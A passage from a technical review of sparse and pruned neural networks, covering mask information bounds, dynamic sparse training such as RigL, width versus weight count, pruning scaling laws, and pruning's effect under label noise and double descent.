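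4. The function consists of a mask and the surviving weights. I is therefore at most the information that the mask holds about the data plus some number of bits for each surviving weight.

Kumar and colleagues call the total in step 4 the effective parameter count, p_eff. Up to constants, the steps combine to give

L ≥ ε √(nd / p_eff), where p_eff = I(mask; data) + b × (number of non-zero weights),

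and b is a logarithmic factor for the precision of each weight. A network with a small p_eff can fit the noise only by being jagged. If the mask ignores the data, its information term is zero and the sparse network counts as small. If the mask comes from training, the network can have more effective parameters than its non-zero weights suggest.

This would explain why good sparse networks exist but are hard to find. Trying every possible mask and keeping the best doesn't avoid the limit, because that search relies on the data just as much.

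The size of the effect is uncertain. A mask that keeps 100,000 of a million weights can hold at most about 469,000 bits, or 4.7 for each surviving weight. If b is 20 or 30, the mask adds at most about a quarter to the bits in the weights themselves. The maximum per surviving weight rises with sparsity, reaching 8.1 bits at 99%, but no one knows how much of this capacity real masks use.

The theory predicts that, at the same number of weights, masks from trained networks let a network memorise more than masks chosen before training. Kumar and colleagues tested this with small networks on random points with random labels, corrupted clothing images and noisy CIFAR-10. Masks made by iterative pruning or by pruning after training let the networks fit more of the training set than masks chosen before training by SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. In a separate test with noisy labels, the network's correlation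 with the noise rose during each round of training and fell after each round of pruning. Adding noise to the gradients removed this correlation, which suggests the gradients carry the information.

These tests agree with the theory, but they measure memorisation rather than accuracy on new data. Iterative pruning also selected its mask by training on the same examples that the network then had to memorise. The theorem gives a condition that is necessary for smooth fitting but not sufficient. It also assumes that the network fits some of the noise, which Kumar and colleagues say does not hold for language models that see each piece of text once.

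The theorem shows that the mask must depend on the data, but not that the information about the data has to come from training all the weights.

### Learning the mask directly

SNIP and GraSP judge each weight separately, although deleting one weight changes how much the others matter. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) choose which weights to keep jointly. They train the dense network briefly, freeze its weights and give each one a probability of being kept. They then use gradient descent to adjust these probabilities so that the pruned network's predictions stay close to the dense network's. Finally, they keep the weights with the highest probabilities and resume training with those alone.

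On ResNet-20 at about 98.6% sparsity, this method reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.2% for SynFlow and 67.7% for SNIP. Iterative pruning with rewinding reached 80.9%, but it took 3,058 epochs in total, compared with 320 for the new method. Shuffling the mask within layers lowered the new method's accuracy, even in a version that searched for the mask at step 0. This shows that pruning an untrained network can do more than set how many weights each layer keeps.

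The results are worse at the sparsities people normally use. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, Arora and Teuscher report 66.3% accuracy, against 71.3% for rewinding and 74.8% for the dense network. That is a loss of 8.5 points, whereas a small dense ResNet-50 of matching size lost 7.9 points in Evci and colleagues' tests. The training setups differ, and the ImageNet search was shorter than the ones on CIFAR-10, but there is no sign of an advantage over the small dense network. The new method beat rewinding only at 99% sparsity and above. The search also has to hold every weight of the large network in memory, even though it trains them only briefly.

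A sparse network can even be found without training the weights at all. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, learned only a mask for a ResNet-50 with frozen random weights. With 91.5% of the weights removed, it classified 83.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ordinary training of a dense ResNet-50 gives about 93%, so the mask can capture much of what a network learns, but far from all of it. They did not compare the result with a trained small dense network.

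### Changing the mask during training

Dynamic sparse training starts with a random mask and improves it along the way. The number of active weights stays the same throughout. RigL, the method that Evci and colleagues introduced, repeats this loop:

1. Train the sparse network for 100 steps.
2. In each layer, drop the active weights with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Compute the gradient for the inactive positions as well, and activate the ones where it is largest, as many as were dropped.
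4. Set the new weights to zero, so that the network's output does not jump, and continue training.

The share of active weights replaced at step t is (α/2)(1 + cos(πt/T)). It starts at α = 30% and falls to zero at step T, about three quarters of the way through training. An older method, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), drops weights the same way but picks the new ones at random.

The next table adds these methods to the earlier ImageNet results for pruned and small dense versions of ResNet-50. The figures in brackets again give the amount of arithmetic used in training, as a multiple of one dense run, assuming the hardware skips zeros.

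| Network | Size matched to 80% sparsity | Size matched to 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% (0.23) | 65.8% (0.10) |
| SNIP | 72.0% (0.23) | 67.2% (0.10) |
| Small dense | 72.1% (0.20) | 68.9% (0.12) |
| SET | 72.9% (0.23) | 69.6% (0.10) |
| RigL | 74.6% (0.23) | 72.0% (0.10) |
| Pruned | 75.6% (0.56) | 73.9% (0.51) |
| Small dense, 5 times the steps | 73.9% (1.01) | 71.3% (0.60) |
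| RigL, 5 times the steps | 76.6% (1.14) | 75.7% (0.52) |
| Pruned, 1.5 times the steps | 76.5% (0.84) | 75.2% (0.76) |

With normal training, RigL beats the small dense network by 2.5 and 3.1 points, although both always had the same number of active weights. Training both for five times as long increases the gap to 2.7 and 4.4 points. A fixed random mask does worse than the small dense network here, so spreading the weights over a larger network does not alone explain RigL's advantage.

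Pruning is still one to two points ahead of RigL when both train for the normal length. With five times the steps, RigL matches the pruned network that trained for 1.5 times the usual length and comes close to the dense network's 76.8%. RigL does better still when it keeps more weights in the smaller layers, reaching 77.1% and 76.4%, but those networks need about twice the arithmetic to classify an image. The 77.1% is also not a clear win over the dense network, which trained only for the normal length.

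### Thin networks with twice the training

Mostafa and Wang (2019), in *Parameter Efficient Training of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Dynamic Sparse Reparameterization*, gave the small dense network more favourable terms. Their method removes weights below a threshold and regrows them at random, sometimes in a different layer. They matched the networks by storage, counting one bit per position for the sparse network's mask, so the thin dense network had roughly 0.7 million more weights on ImageNet. They also trained the dense network for twice as many epochs as the sparse one.

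| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask, twice the epochs | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Thin dense, twice the epochs | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| Pruned | 73.2% | 70.3% |
| Dynamic sparse | 73.3% | 71.6% |
| Full dense | 74.9% | 74.9% |

The dynamic network still did best, but by only 0.9 points in each column. At 90% sparsity, the thin dense network did better than the pruned one. That pruning result looks weak, since the pruned network was 4.6 points below the large network it came from, while gradual pruning in other studies lost fewer than three points at the same nominal sparsity. The evidence that Mostafa and Wang's method matches pruning is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats training a thin dense network.

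To test whether their method had merely found a good mask, they also trained networks with the final mask from the start, once with new random weights and once with the original starting weights. Both versions performed worse than the dynamic network, despite training for twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-10 the two versions did not differ significantly, so the final network was not a lottery ticket. Yet the mask could stop changing after some initial epochs without harm, provided that training continued from the current weights. Trying out different connections early in training seems to lead to better weights, and the final mask alone cannot reproduce that benefit.

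### How many weights does training try?

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, suggest that a dynamic network gets the benefit of a large one by using its weights in turn. They call this in-time over-parameterisation and measure it with the exploration rate R, the fraction of all the positions in the large network that have been active at some point:

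R = |M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mᵤ| / N

Here Mₖ is the set of active positions after the k-th mask change, and N is the number of weights in the dense network. A fixed mask at 90% sparsity has R = 0.1. If each mask change replaces 30% of the active weights with randomly chosen ones, R reaches 0.9 after about 67 changes.

Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of network with SET and varied the number of steps between mask updates, which changes R without changing the length of training. More frequent updates raised R, and accuracy rose too, up to a point. When the mask changed every 10 or 30 steps, the simple fully connected network and a ResNet-34 explored every position but did much worse than with a fixed mask. New weights start at zero, and they had too little time to grow before the next update removed them.

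Dynamic sparse training therefore has to keep a weight long enough to tell whether it is useful. On CIFAR, 200 epochs at 128 images per step come to about 78,000 steps, which leaves room for only 52 mask updates if they are 1,500 steps apart. This helps to explain why the method gains so much from longer runs. When Liu and colleagues extended the training with long gaps between updates, accuracy rose substantially at every sparsity, and a ResNet-34 with 98% of its weights missing matched the dense network on CIFAR-100. Networks with fixed masks remained the least accurate after the same extended training, so the gain did not come from the extra steps alone.

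### Trying weights in turn or having them all at once

On image classification, a sparse network that tries many weights over the course of training can get most of the benefit of having them all at once. The best evidence is RigL's result on ImageNet, where a network with no more than 10% of the weights active at any time came within about one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy. It took five times as many training steps, however, and none of these comparisons trained the pruned network for that many.

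The better approach depends on whether the hardware can skip zeros. If it can, RigL's long run at 90% sparsity takes about as much compute as ordinary pruning and gives 1.8 points more accuracy. On ordinary hardware, it takes about as much compute as five dense runs, and pruning for 1.5 times the normal length is the better choice. Liu and Wang similarly recommend dense training for accuracy when resources allow, and sparse training when the model is too large for that.

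RigL doesn't do entirely without the large network either. Most of that network's weights are zero at any moment, but every 100 steps RigL computes a gradient for all the missing weights and uses it to choose which connections to try next. This seems to improve accuracy. At 80% sparsity, RigL reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while SET, which chooses new connections at random, levelled off at around 75% however long it trained.

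## Is it the width or the number of weights that helps?

Widening a dense network adds weights as well as neurons, so either could explain why a wider network does better. Doubling the width of a square layer, for example, quadruples its weight count. A pruned network has as few weights as a small dense network but is as wide as a large one. If width alone explains why it does better than the small dense network, this result is weak evidence for training first and pruning afterwards.

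Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, widened image networks while keeping the number of weights fixed. Most of the benefit of wider networks came from the width itself rather than from having more weights, as long as the wider, sparser networks could still fit their training data.

### Three ways to widen without adding weights

They tried three methods:

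- **Low-rank layers.** Replace each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a 1,000 by 50 matrix times a 50 by 1,000 matrix has only 100,000.
- **Bottlenecks.** Widen every other layer and narrow the layers in between.
- **A fixed random mask.** Widen the layers, set randomly chosen weights to zero before training and keep them at zero.

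Only the mask isolates the effect of width. Splitting the matrices made ResNet-18 clearly less accurate before any widening. The split network could compute exactly the same functions, but splitting changes the path that gradient descent takes. Widening then recovered some accuracy, but usually not enough to match the ordinary network. Bottlenecks make half the layers narrower, and widening the networks that had them improved only the smallest one, by a small amount.

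A mask removes weights without removing or reordering layers. This one is random, so it carries no information about the data, unlike a mask taken from a trained parent network. The procedure removes weights from the largest layer until it is the same size as the next largest, then from both, and so on, so small layers often keep all their weights. Golubeva and colleagues chose this layout because it worked best of those they tried.

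### ResNet-18 on ImageNet

Width here means the number of channels in the first layer, and the other layers scale with it. Every sparse network has 11.7 million weights.

| Width | Weights in the dense network | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | – |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 70.66% |
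| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 70.53% |

Going from width 64 to 181 raises test accuracy by 2.88 points when the number of weights grows too, and by 2.63 points when the number of weights stays fixed. Width alone therefore gives about 91% of the gain. At width 256, where the sparse network keeps only 6.5% of its possible connections, the share drops to 65%. Test accuracy starts to fall at about the same width as training accuracy, which suggests that the network no longer has enough connections to fit the data.

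Golubeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the smallest dense network and used it for all the others. This favours the small network, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the sparse networks' lead over it. But the wide dense networks might also have improved with their own settings, in which case the 91% figure would be too high. Most of the ImageNet figures come from single runs, although in two checks accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points between random seeds.

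On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, width helped most on harder tasks and in small networks that could not fit all their training examples. Width therefore helps partly because it makes the training data easier to fit. It also helped networks that already fitted every training example, but less.

The best network can be very sparse. On MNIST, Golubeva and colleagues took 3,970 weights, enough for five fully connected hidden neurons, and spread them over as many as 640. Accuracy rose from about 90% with five neurons to 96.3% with 80 or 160, then fell with wider layers. The networks with 80 and 160 neurons had 6% and 3% of the possible connections. The best networks kept over 80% of the connections to the output. If a network with 160 hidden neurons keeps all its output connections, each hidden neuron is connected to about 15 of the 784 pixels.

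Width also helped a version of the network without the non-linear step, which reached 92.7% with 40 neurons. Golubeva and colleagues take this as evidence that width does more than add capacity. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because a layer of five linear neurons must produce the scores for ten classes from only five numbers, and widening the layer to ten neurons removes that limit.

### Where a random mask does not help

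In the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, however, both Evci and colleagues and Mostafa and Wang found that a small dense network outperformed a wide one with a fixed random mask. The layout of the zeros may explain part of this difference, since Evci and colleagues removed the same fraction of weights from most layers, while Golubeva and colleagues protected the small layers. The architectures and training recipes also differ, and no experiment here separates these causes. Increasing width at a fixed weight count can clearly help, but it does not do so reliably.

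How well sparse networks perform also depends on the data, because a neuron connected to only a few inputs loses less information when the other inputs repeat it. When Dey and colleagues compressed the MNIST images to their 200 most informative features, accuracy fell faster as they removed connections. On speech recordings with few input features, large sparse networks still tended to beat small dense ones, but the trend was much less clear.

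Golubeva and colleagues trained networks that were sparse from the first step and did not prune trained ones. Their results therefore support using wide, sparse networks, but not training a large network and then pruning it. If anything, they weaken the case for pruning after training, because some of a pruned network's advantage over a small dense one may come from its wide, sparse layout.

### A possible explanation from kernels

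Golubeva and colleagues suggest that a wide sparse network works better because it behaves more like an infinitely wide one. They compare networks by their kernels, which measure how similar two inputs are. For an untrained network with one hidden layer, the kernel is the product of a hidden neuron's outputs for the two inputs, averaged over all the hidden neurons. This average depends heavily on the random starting weights in a narrow network, but it approaches a fixed value as the network widens. Under certain conditions, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to fitting a linear model with a fixed kernel.

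For n hidden neurons, d inputs and a fraction k of the connections kept, the average squared distance from the infinite-width kernel is approximately

(1/4d) × [¼(1/√k − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²)].

The first term comes from missing connections and grows as k falls. The second comes from random variation between neurons and shrinks as n grows. With a fixed number of weights, n × k is constant, so widening the network increases the first term and reduces the second. Their total is lowest when k is about √(nk/4d). With enough weights for eight dense neurons on MNIST, nk is 8 and d is 784, so the best network keeps about 5% of its connections and has roughly 160 neurons.

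In tests with this budget, the kernel distance and the test error were lowest at similar widths. This is encouraging, but the tests used one hidden layer and 2,048 training digits, and a correlation does not show that the kernel causes the improvement. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent random vectors. It describes untrained networks with random masks, so it cannot explain pruned networks, whose masks depend on trained weights.

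### Trading depth for width

Another way to widen a network without adding weights is to remove layers. In dense language models this helps only up to a point. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues for wider, shallower Transformers, and its results show that too much depth is harmful. At about 1.1 billion parameters, going from 80 layers of width 1,024 to 24 layers of width 1,792 lowered the loss from 2.978 to 2.821. But going further, to 12 layers of width 2,560, raised it to 2.847, despite slightly more parameters. At about 3 billion parameters, the best of four models had 40 layers.

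The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, not counting the embeddings (which turn words into numbers). The 36-layer model was consistently better than the wider nine-layer model. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of width because they change depth too, but they do show that widening a network can make it worse if it has to lose layers to stay the same size.

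### Does a wider start leave a smaller pruned network?

Anyone who plans to prune must choose how wide to make the parent network. Two studies seem to disagree about how that width affects the size of the pruned network.

Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, trained networks of very different sizes on data in which 20% of the examples had scrambled labels. They pruned each network in rounds, removing a fifth of the weights and retraining each time, and recorded the pruned size that gave the lowest test error.

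| Data and network | Weights at the start | Weights left | Test error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 45,200 | 6,061 | 4.8% |
| | 443,000 | 6,377 | 6.4% |
| | 8,841,000 | 17,094 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 128,271 | 17,211 | 14.1% |
| | 1,689,080 | 19,647 | 13.0% |
| | 23,725,050 | 57,356 | 12.9% |

Starting from a network 196 times larger produced a pruned network only 2.8 times larger on MNIST, and starting from one 185 times larger produced one only 3.3 times larger on CIFAR-10. Arora and colleagues conclude that the final size mostly reflects how hard the task is. Three different convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 also pruned to similar sizes, about 39,000 to 45,000 weights, and tasks with fewer classes needed fewer weights. Starting wider did not reliably make the pruned network more accurate. It roughly doubled the error on MNIST and slightly lowered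 it on CIFAR-10.

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the pruned network grows much more with the size of its parent. They deleted the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time, until validation accuracy had dropped by 5%. Their smallest fully connected network kept 71% of its 23,920 weights, and the largest kept 32% of its 1,931,000. The pruned networks had about 17,000 and 620,000 weights, so a parent 81 times larger left a network 37 times larger. Even after pruning, the largest network had more weights than the next largest had before pruning. Their ResNets kept between 53% and 55% of their weights at every width.

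The main difference is probably retraining. Arora and colleagues retrained after each cut, which let the surviving weights compensate for the deleted ones. Schoots and colleagues did not, because they wanted to know how many weights the trained network was using. A network may use many weights and still be able to work with few after retraining. In the toy run by Bebchuk and Shavit described earlier, for example, the ticket nearly matched the full network only after retraining.

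The stopping rules and the labels also differ. Arora and colleagues stopped at the lowest test error, and under label noise the network could no longer fit every wrong label by then. That stopping point may depend more on the data than on the starting width. Schoots and colleagues added no noise and measured how much damage the network could take. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference contributes.

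Schoots and colleagues looked for reasons why wide networks use more weights. One possibility is that weights that start small stay small, so every width has the same share of dispensable weights. To test this, they compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training. They expected an overlap of 16% by chance, which is correct as a share of all weights, but the overlap cannot exceed 40% on that measure and they report values near 59%. Other possible reasons are that wide networks learn different functions or give each neuron a more specialised job, but the evidence for both is preliminary.

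Wider networks do not always use their extra neurons. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks that learned to play the video game Pong ended up with between 3 and 14 active neurons in a layer, whether the layer had 32, 64 or 128. Two runs at width 128 ended with 5 and 14, so chance mattered more than width. The experiment covers only six runs of one simple game, and it counts neurons instead of weights.

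Bebchuk and Shavit found that lottery tickets in their toy networks were more accurate when the parent network was wider. At 75% sparsity, tickets from a parent with 16 hidden neurons lost a noticeable amount of accuracy, while tickets from parents with 128 or more were close to perfect. But a wider parent pruned by the same percentage keeps more weights, so this result, like ordinary width experiments, doesn't separate the effect of width from that of the number of weights.

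### A formula for the error of pruned networks

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, give the most useful answer to how wide the starting network should be. They retrained after every round of pruning, as Arora and colleagues did, but used normal labels and compared weight counts at equal error. Their data cover 4,301 pruned ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 8 to 98 layers and widths from one-sixteenth to four times the standard width.

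As pruning proceeds, the error first stays almost flat, then rises steadily, then levels off when the network is ruined. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the middle part is a straight line. Let l be the depth, w the width relative to the standard network and k the fraction of weights kept. The formula combines them into one number,

m = l^φ × w^ψ × k,

and predicts the error as

ε = ε₀ × [(m² + p²(ε₁/ε₀)^(2/γ)) / (m² + p²)]^(γ/2).

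Here ε₀ is the error before pruning, ε₁ is the error of the ruined network, γ is the slope of the middle part, and p sets where that part meets the upper plateau. The formula gives ε₀ when m is large and ε₁ when m is close to zero. In between, it reduces to about ε₁(p/m)^γ, which doesn't depend on the parent's error. Two networks with the same m then have the same error, even if one is far sparser.

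The number of remaining weights is proportional to l × w² × k, which differs from m. At a fixed depth and error, a wider parent can lose a larger fraction of its weights. Specifically, k is proportional to w^(−ψ), so the number of weights left is proportional to w^(2 − ψ). Rosenfeld and colleagues found that starting too large leaves more weights at the same error, which means ψ is below 2. If ψ were 1.5, for example, doubling the width would leave 41% more weights.

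Starting too small is also a mistake. Error rises gradually at first, and the smallest network for a given error has always lost some accuracy to pruning. It is therefore better to prune a larger, more accurate parent until its error rises to the target than to stop pruning a smaller parent as soon as its accuracy starts to drop. This supports Zhu and Gupta's advice to start with a network 5 to 10 times the target size, and their warning against starting with the largest one available. The formula's estimates of the smallest possible number of weights were within 25% of the actual values.

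The formula has five fitted constants, and its predictions on CIFAR-10 are typically off by about 6% of the error, compared with a variation of 3.4% between random seeds. It also fits 274 pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, where Rosenfeld and colleagues varied the width but not the depth. Predicting the error of large networks from small ones worked on CIFAR-10 but was unstable on ImageNet.

They left out networks so large that extra width or depth made the unpruned network worse, so the formula does not establish how pruning behaves in that range. Arora and colleagues included such networks, and as their dense ResNet-18s grew from 128,000 to 1.7 million weights, the error rose from 14.3% to 18.7% before falling again. For ordinary training with correct labels, the formula implies that the parent should be somewhat larger than the target network, and that an even larger parent leaves a larger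 network after pruning.

### Where the connections go

Networks with equal widths and weight counts can still differ in which neurons are connected. Dey and colleagues found that, at very low densities, random connections did worse than patterns that gave every neuron in a layer the same number of connections. This is probably because random removal leaves some neurons with no connections. If neurons have three incoming connections on average, about 5% will have none.

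Golubeva and colleagues compared removing individual weights from convolutional layers with removing all the weights between a pair of channels. The two methods usually gave similar results, but in the smallest networks with few connections, removing individual weights was up to three points better on the CIFAR datasets.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, show mathematically how the pattern can affect generalisation. They study networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron sees small patches of the input and applies the same weights to every patch. An example shows the idea:

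1. Take three numbers that give a random point on a sphere, and put two zeros after each, which makes an input of nine numbers.
2. Let each neuron see three neighbouring positions at a time. Every patch then contains one of the numbers and two zeros, so all patches lie along a single line.
3. Alternatively, let each neuron see every third position. One patch now contains all three numbers, and the patches from different inputs are spread over the sphere.

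The number of connections is the same in both cases. On the sphere, a neuron can respond to one training example alone, which makes memorising easy. On the line, most examples lie between others, so a neuron cannot respond to just one of them.

The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the largest curvature of the training loss is at most 2/η. In sharper places, the steps overshoot. In practice the curvature often rises until it hovers around this limit, known as the edge of stability. Liang and colleagues prove that staying within the limit bounds the total size of the neurons' weights, counting more heavily the neurons that respond more widely. This prevents a neuron that responds to many patches from having large weights, but still allows them in one that responds to a single patch.

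When inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and patches are small, the limit guarantees that the gap between training and test error shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/6) as the number of examples n grows. Fully connected networks have no useful guarantee of this kind on such data. But if each example with a non-zero label contains a distinctive patch, a network can fit any set of labels and remain stable, so sparse connections alone do not prevent overfitting.

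Photographs are closer to the favourable case. In CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variation among 3 by 3 patches, which have 27 numbers each, while it takes more than 100 directions to account for as much of the variation among whole images. When Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, a convolutional network resisted the noise and a fully connected one of the same width memorised it. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern of connections, because the number of incoming weights per neuron also differed, at 27 in the convolutional network and 3,072 in the fully connected one. The nine-number example does isolate it, but only for a very simple network and data built for the purpose.

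## When does a pruned network beat the dense network it came from?

On clean image data, a pruned network usually beats the dense original only because it has trained for longer, and the original catches up if it gets the same training. Pruning itself helps when a large network would otherwise memorise wrong labels, and probably also when the training set is very small. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, pruned networks have beaten dense ones by much wider margins, apparently because large dense networks train badly.

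### Pruning's schedule without the pruning

Researchers still used the old explanation, that fewer weights mean less overfitting, after the small networks of the 1980s. Jin and colleagues quote a 2015 paper by Han, Pool and colleagues that attributed an improvement to "pruning finding the right capacity of the network".

To test this, Jin and colleagues trained a control network for as long as the pruned network and with the same learning-rate schedule, but removed none of its weights. The schedule came from learning-rate rewinding, a pruning method that Renda, Frankle and Carbin introduced in 2020. It resets the learning rate, but not the weights, after each cut. On CIFAR-10, for example, VGG-16 first trains for 160 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold after epoch 80 and again after epoch 120. Each round then removes the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, returns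 the learning rate to its value at epoch 10 and trains the network for another 150 epochs. Getting down to about 1% of the weights takes 20 rounds, or more than 3,000 epochs.

The control had the same test error, within the variation between runs, as every pruned VGG-16 that kept more than 1% of its weights. The next table gives test errors for several networks at the sparsity or training length that did best on validation data.

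| Network and data | Dense, trained once | Dense, pruning's full schedule | Pruned by magnitude | Pruned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.0% | 29.9% | 30.2% |

A pruned network did better than the dense control only on MNIST. Resetting both the weights and the learning rate gave an error of 1.5%, against 1.8% for the control, which was a long training run of the dense network. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the pruned network and the control both had an error of 23.4%.

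So these pruned networks beat a dense parent trained once, but not one trained for as long as they were. Pruning can still be useful for compression, since VGG-16 lost almost 99% of its weights without doing worse than the control.

### Better training and less memorising

Jin and colleagues then looked at how pruning changes the loss on individual training examples. They ranked the examples by how far networks' predictions early in training were from the correct answers, averaged over ten networks. Examples that rank high tend to cause large weight updates, so they influence what the network learns the most.

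At the sparsity with the lowest validation error, the pruned networks fitted the training data at least as well as the dense networks they came from, in every group of examples. If pruning helped by reducing overfitting, as the old explanation has it, they should have fitted the training data less closely. The change in loss was between 3.5 and 71 times as large for the top fifth of examples as for the rest. Training the dense network for longer also lowered the loss on almost every group.

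A second effect appeared at higher sparsity, where a VGG-16 with 99.1% of its weights removed had a lower test error than the dense network it came from, despite a higher training loss on most groups of examples. ResNet-20 behaved the same way at 83.2% sparsity. The images whose loss rose most were untypical of their class, and some had ambiguous or wrong labels, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3. When a network has too few weights to fit every example, its fit worsens first on the hardest ones, and not learning some of those improves generalisation.

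### Wrong labels

Standard datasets contain few wrong labels, so Jin and colleagues added more by changing a share of the training labels at random. Pruning then lowered VGG-16's test error on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 points at 15% noise, 16.1 at 30% and 34.6 at 60%, though most of their tables imply about 37 points at 60%. In 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, the best pruned network beat the dense network it came from, and it matched the dense network in the other two.

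| Wrong labels | Dense, trained once | Dense, pruning's full schedule | Pruned | Narrower dense, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 25.3% | 26.8% |

The dense network's test error is close to the share of wrong labels, roughly as expected if it had memorised them. Its training loss also suggests memorisation. At 15% noise, its average loss on the wrongly labelled images was 0.06, equivalent to giving the wrong label a probability of about 94%. In the pruned network that loss was 3.28, or a probability of about 4%. The loss on correctly labelled images rose much less, from 0.03 in the dense network to 0.31 in the pruned one.

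Dense networks trained longer, on pruning's full schedule, still did worse than the pruned networks in 9 of the 13 noisy tests. One exception was ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 15% noise, where the dense network's error was 25.95% and the pruned network's was 26.15%.

Having fewer weights does help when labels are noisy, as the old explanation predicts, but making the network narrower gives most of the benefit of pruning. Narrowing VGG-16 gave about two thirds of pruning's improvement at 15% noise and more than nine tenths at 60%. For ResNet-20 the two methods tied at every noise level, and on MNIST at 15% noise the narrower network did almost four points better than the pruned one. Jin and colleagues write that pruning beat narrowing by 0.36 points on ImageNet with noisy labels, but their table shows the narrower network ahead by 1.4 points.

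These narrower networks also had far less training than the pruned ones. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, pruning each network only once and giving the narrower networks the same number of training steps. With noisy labels, the two approaches then had similar test errors and raised the loss on many of the same examples. This suggests that small dense networks come much closer to matching pruned ones when many labels are wrong than when the data is clean.

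The choice of weights to remove matters less than one might expect. Random pruning did better than magnitude pruning in 9 of the 13 noisy tests. Resetting the surviving weights to early values also helped. The largest gain was on MNIST at 15% noise, where the error fell from 10.0% to 4.4%. Resetting may help because learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights, starts each round from weights that have already memorised some wrong labels.

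A pruned network can also help to train a better dense one. Jin and colleagues removed every training example that the best pruned network misclassified, then trained the full dense network on the rest. The dense network's extra weights did no harm once most of the wrong labels were gone. When 30% of the original labels were wrong, the dense VGG-16 trained this way had an error of 10.1%, compared with 15.2% for the pruned network.

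### Moderate pruning can make overfitting worse

Those gains come from the best sparsity for each network. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, traced test accuracy over the whole range and found that pruning can hurt before it helps. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a small fully connected network on MNIST, with 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels scrambled. They pruned in rounds, rewinding to an early step each time. As sparsity rose, the networks went through four phases:

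1. At low sparsity, training and test accuracy stay close to those of the dense network.
2. Near the point where the network can only just fit all its labels, test accuracy falls, although training accuracy has hardly dropped.
3. At higher sparsity, generally above 90%, the network can no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises.
4. When too few weights remain, training and test accuracy both collapse.

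The first three phases are the double descent of dense networks in reverse. Pruning, rather than narrowing, takes the network back through the interpolation threshold. More label noise moves the second phase to lower sparsity and the third to higher sparsity. The pattern also appeared with random pruning, fine-tuning, learning-rate rewinding and new random weights in each round.

The drop in test accuracy from moderate pruning appeared only with added label noise. It also mostly disappeared when He and colleagues took each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final one. Best accuracy tended to rise, with only a slight dip, until sparsity was well past 90%. Much of the harm from moderate pruning therefore comes late in training, and stopping at the right time can avoid it.

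The phases can also make a lottery ticket less accurate than a network with the same mask and new random weights, which reverses their usual ranking. The random networks reached the second and third phases at lower sparsity than the tickets. At some sparsities, the random networks had already started to recover while the tickets were still getting worse, so the random networks were clearly more accurate.

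This fits with Jin and colleagues' results. Both groups found that heavy pruning stops a network from memorising wrong labels. Jin and colleagues also found that light pruning slightly lowered ResNet-20's loss on wrong labels, so it memorised them better. Such a change could lower test accuracy in the second phase, but comparing the parent with the best pruned network would not reveal a dip in between.

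The networks also differ in how well they fit the wrong labels. ResNet-20 is so small that even the dense version was far from fitting them all at 15% noise, where its average loss on the wrong labels was 2.63. Before any pruning, it was already past the point where He and colleagues' second phase occurs. VGG-16 fit nearly all its wrong labels, and He and colleagues report double descent for that network on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise.

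### Pruning as a disturbance

*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff in Neural Network Pruning* (Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation, that pruning helps by disturbing the network. According to Jin and colleagues' summary of the paper, networks that lost more accuracy immediately after each cut tended to generalise better in the end. On this account, deleting weights acts like injecting noise into them, which pushes training towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Many researchers associate flatness with good generalisation.

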